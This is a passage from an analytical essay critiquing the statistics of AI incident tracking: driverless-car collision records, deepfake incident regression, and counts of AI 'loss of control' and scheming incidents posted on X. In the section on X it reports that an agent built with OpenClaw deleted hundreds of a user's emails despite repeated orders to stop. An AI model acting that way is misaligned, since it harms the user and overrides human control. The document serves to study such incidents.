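For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly incidents from January 2019 onwards with the collision reports that California required from companies testing autonomous vehicles. They report 85 months of overlap, although the dates they give span 74. The news-based database has between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the compulsory reports have up to 22 collisions.

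The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Shifting the news series by two months, to allow for late coverage, raised it to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

The correlation is low partly because the monthly counts are small. The 793 collision reports come to about ten a month, with a standard deviation of perhaps 5. If journalists had picked one collision in twelve at random, the news counts would correlate with the full record at only about 0.4, because so few incidents would reach the news each month. The observed correlation is lower still, so the news probably also covers different events, including some outside California.

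Abraham and colleagues then applied their phase rules to each series separately. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because more than half of the months had no news-based incident and so fell into the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The two series could not agree in those months, since every month had at least one collision and the collision series therefore never entered that phase.

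They also searched both series for change points with the PELT algorithm, which divides a series into segments with constant means. It adds a segment only if this reduces the sum of squared deviations by more than a fixed penalty.

| Change point | News-based incidents | Compulsory collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | yes |
| February 2021 | yes | yes |
| December 2021 | | yes |
| October 2022 | yes | |
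| August 2023 | | yes |
| November 2024 | yes | yes |

Two of the five changes in the collision series also appear in the news-based one, but these matches could be coincidence. All six distinct dates across the two series fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. With about 14 such dates to choose from, two or more of the three news-based changes would match changes in the collision series by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

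Abraham and colleagues set the change-point penalty at 2.43 for both series after checking how well the resulting dates matched known events, so that match is not independent evidence. If the monthly values have a variance of one, a penalty that low would usually produce at least one change point in pure noise.

### Cruise's suspension and other known events

In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise and Waymo had accounted for most of California's reported collisions. Abraham and colleagues separated the reports by company and found that Cruise's fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, with a change point at the suspension. The average of the news-based series was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months from the suspension than before it, because journalists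 were writing about Cruise.

The compulsory record clearly passed this test, but the test was easy. If seven collisions are expected, a single month with none favours a shutdown over business as usual by about 80 to 1, even with α = 0.2. More importantly, the suspension reduced the miles driven, which lowers the number of collisions even if the rate per mile stays the same. The drop in reports therefore cannot show whether this record would reveal a safer fleet. A halved collision rate would be a more relevant test. Starting from ten collisions a month with α = 0.2, it would take about five months to reach 20 to 1, and the analyst would also need the mileage.

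Abraham and colleagues tested 17 dated events in the news-based series, including fatal crashes, new regulations and launches, by comparing the six months before and after each one. None had a statistically significant effect. The count fell after four of the nine events they expected to raise it, and rose after four of the eight they expected to lower it. They suggest that companies react so quickly to a fatal crash that the effects of the crash and the response cancel out. A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents to detect most changes. With about four in each six-month window, the rate would have to change roughly fourfold to reach significance even in a single test, and Abraham and colleagues corrected for 17 tests.

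They had more success reading the reports. They identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 from the database alone, and two of these dates correspond to shifts in the collision record. They conclude that a panel of experts should declare the phase of a harm, with models as one input. However, they already knew the industry's history, so a panel judging current events would have a harder task. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the count mostly reflect miles driven. This may well be true of driverless cars, but an analysis that assumes it cannot test whether a fleet's safety has changed.

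### Crashes per mile

The study's only direct estimate of a rate comes from dividing incidents by mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the news-based database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted monthly rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, roughly halving from about 2.2 to 1.1 over the four years. However, the p-value is 0.27, so this decline cannot be statistically distinguished from no change.

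The estimated level of the incident rate is even less reliable than its trend. Abraham and colleagues note that their figure of 1.67 incidents per million miles is similar to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States, but rightly warn against the comparison. The database includes near misses and software faults that police would not record, omits most minor collisions, and counts some incidents outside California even though all the miles were driven there. Compulsory reports, at about ten a month, would give a rate of roughly 20 collisions per million miles over the same mileage, twelve times the news-based figure. That rate is too high, because it includes crashes by commercial vehicles whose miles are missing from the total.

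Monthly mileage peaked at 1.05 million in August 2023, two months before Cruise stopped, and averaged about 375,000 in the year to November 2024. A switching model without a mileage offset would almost certainly have placed a regime change between the two.

### How the choice of α affected the deepfake result

The deepfake series is denser, with 296 incidents in the 103 months to September 2025, and Abraham and colleagues did use a negative binomial regression for it. No one counts how often people make deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention and modeled the trend with a smooth curve. They then ran PELT on the regression's residuals.

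They set α at 1.5. The log-likelihood was −163.5 at that value and −151.2 at 0.5, so the counts were about 200,000 times as probable with the smaller α. The best-fitting value may be lower still, because 0.5 was the lowest value they tried.

The paper's stated reason for setting α to 1.5 is that values below 1 left residuals too smooth for PELT to find changes in, with a dispersion ratio near zero. This ratio is the actual scatter divided by the scatter the model predicts, and it should be close to one. The paper's own figures contradict this explanation. The ratio was 1.85 for the Poisson model, in which α is zero, and 0.48 with α = 1.5, so at α = 0.5 it should lie between the two. At 1.5 the model predicts about twice as much scatter as the data contain.

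A high α makes PELT more likely to report a shift because it reduces the relative weight of months with high expected counts in the regression. As in the harbour seal surveys, a month's weight levels off at 1/α as its expected count grows. With α = 0.5, a month with 13 expected incidents has almost ten times the weight of one with 0.2, but with α = 1.5 it has only about four times as much. The fitted curve then follows the recent surge less closely and leaves more of it in the residuals, where PELT can detect it.

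In a switching model, a high α would have the opposite effect, because it makes a run of high months easier to dismiss as noise. One month can provide at most 0.39 nats of evidence for a halving with α = 0.5, and at most 0.13 nats with α = 1.5. An analyst should therefore estimate α from the counts and not tune it to get a clearer result in the next step of the analysis.

Abraham and colleagues' main finding is a shift to a higher level of risk in March 2022. A shift of this kind appeared with every α they tried between 0.5 and 2, but its date is less certain. Changing how quickly old tools lose weight in the exposure index moved the date to between September 2021 and February 2022. They link the shift to the release of popular face-swapping tools, including Roop, but elsewhere in the paper they credit Roop with an explosion in 2023.

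The PELT search used the logarithm of each month's count relative to its fitted value, which is undefined when the count is zero. Before 2022 the database recorded only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month on average, so most months had none. Any analysis of this kind has to substitute some number for zero, and the estimated level before the shift depends on that number.

For the same reason, the study's evidence that one policy worked is very weak. Adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations in the three months after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002), and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that early action by platforms can suppress deepfakes. At the average rate for that period, each three-month window would contain about one incident. A few months earlier, adjusted risk had risen by almost the same amount after Facebook launched a competition to improve deepfake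 detection, and the competition is unlikely to have caused more deepfakes.

Whether the problem still appears to be getting worse also depends on the exposure index. The raw count peaked between February and September 2025, at 13.2 incidents a month. Adjusted for the index, which rose as the tools gained GitHub stars, risk in those months was close to its average for the whole series. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk actually fell or the index grew faster than the incidents.

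### Loss-of-control incidents on X

*Scheming in the wild* is based on a search of X posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has continued that search as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Recorded incidents rose from 65 to 319 between October 2025 and March 2026, then stood at 158 in June and 306 in July. The first two figures are totals for 32 days, not calendar months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give enough detail to work out the period between them. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the Centre's August report, gives the later figures.

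| Period | Days | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| 13 March to 31 May | 80 | about 400 | about 5 |
| June | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

The spring figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the counts for the other periods from the observatory's running total of 1,664 on 9 August. It assumes that the total starts in October 2025 and that early August continued at the rate of the preceding weeks. If all 1,664 incidents occurred in 2026, as Sina's headline states, the spring average would rise to about 8 a day.

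Several outlets called July a record, although its 306 incidents were fewer than the 319 of February and March. The record was for the 30 days to 7 August, when the observatory counted 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Sina. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026) gives more than 330 incidents for July, which matches the 30-day window and not the calendar month. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives the calendar figure, more than 300. The record was narrow, since 10.5 a day comes to 315 incidents in 30 days, and the difference of 23 is less than one standard deviation of the difference between two such counts, even if they are Poisson.

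### How much of the rise could be noise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the first rise using daily counts. A Mann–Whitney test compared every day in the first window with every day in the last, and the later day had more incidents in 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half (p = 5 × 10⁻¹²). A Poisson regression over all 152 days gave growth of about 47 per cent a month. The trend remained after they adjusted for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). When they replaced the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows for overdispersion, the p-value rose to 0.006, so the trend was still significant but the evidence for it looked much weaker.

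The growth of 47 per cent a month did not continue. If it had, July would have had about 60 incidents a day, six times the actual number. The series looks more like a jump in February, a fall in spring and a second jump in July. A two-regime model would describe that pattern well, but a single regime with moderate scatter might too.

The count rose from 158 in June to 306 in July. The logarithm of the ratio 306/158 is 0.66, and its variance is 1/158 + 1/306 + 2α by the formula used for the running example.

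| Monthly α | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 0.10 | 6.7 |
| 0.006 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.0 |

Once α exceeds about 0.05, a near doubling from one month to the next is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. An α of 0.05 means conditions typically push a month's expected count up or down by 22 per cent, which is modest for a record that depends on what people choose to post. The larger rise, from 65 to 319, stays significant until α reaches about 0.32.

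The daily counts give some idea of the true monthly α. They averaged 4.6 incidents a day, with a variance about 1.8 times what a Poisson model predicts, so the daily α is roughly 0.17. If each day's disturbance were independent, a month would average out 30 of them, the monthly α would be only 0.006, and the July rise would be very hard to explain as noise. If a disturbance lasted the whole month, the monthly α would also be about 0.17 and the rise would be unremarkable. Noise becomes a plausible explanation when disturbances last longer than about nine days.

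Interest in a single event can last more than two weeks. An agent built with the OpenClaw software deleted hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, and the search found 112 posts about it spread over 17 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged these posts into one incident, but such a widely discussed event may also prompt other users to share failures of their own, which would raise the count. A new model or agent tool could also raise the count for several weeks.

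The longer series supports the same conclusion. If the rate had been constant since February, the counts for February to March, June and July would imply a monthly α of about 0.1. Three values are far too few for a reliable estimate, and assuming a constant rate means counting every real change as scatter. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the monthly α is safely below 0.05.

The fivefold rise over the first five months is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may reflect exposure or reporting as much as behaviour. Posts that passed the first screening for scheming grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI grew 1.3-fold, so general interest explains only part of the rise. Use of AI also grew, and would have risen about 1.65-fold in the four months between the two windows at the 350 per cent a year that Trout and colleagues estimated. That leaves a threefold increase per unit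 of use. Agents may have spread much faster than AI in general, since OpenClaw and several new coding models appeared during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use of agents, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes, but they cannot separate these with their data.

### Growth in the news archives

The AI Incident Database has grown more steadily. It added just over 60 incidents in June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. Atherton's totals average 36 a month for the three months to January 2026 and 49 a month for May to July, and the pace was still a little under 50 a month in mid-September.

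The increase from 30 to 49 a month is 3.3 standard errors if the counts are Poisson. If the counts also have extra scatter that is independent from month to month, the increase is no longer significant once the dispersion parameter α reaches about 0.05, the same threshold as for the July rise on X. Scatter of that size would not be surprising, because the incidents are counted by date of entry, which depends on the editors' workload.

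A total like this also mixes very different events. MIT classifies the database's incidents by type and finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the incidents. Much of the growth therefore comes from people misusing working tools. Fixing a fault in a chatbot or a car would remove perhaps one or two entries a month from a total that has risen for unrelated reasons.

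Readers still treat the archive as a measure of how common incidents are. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".
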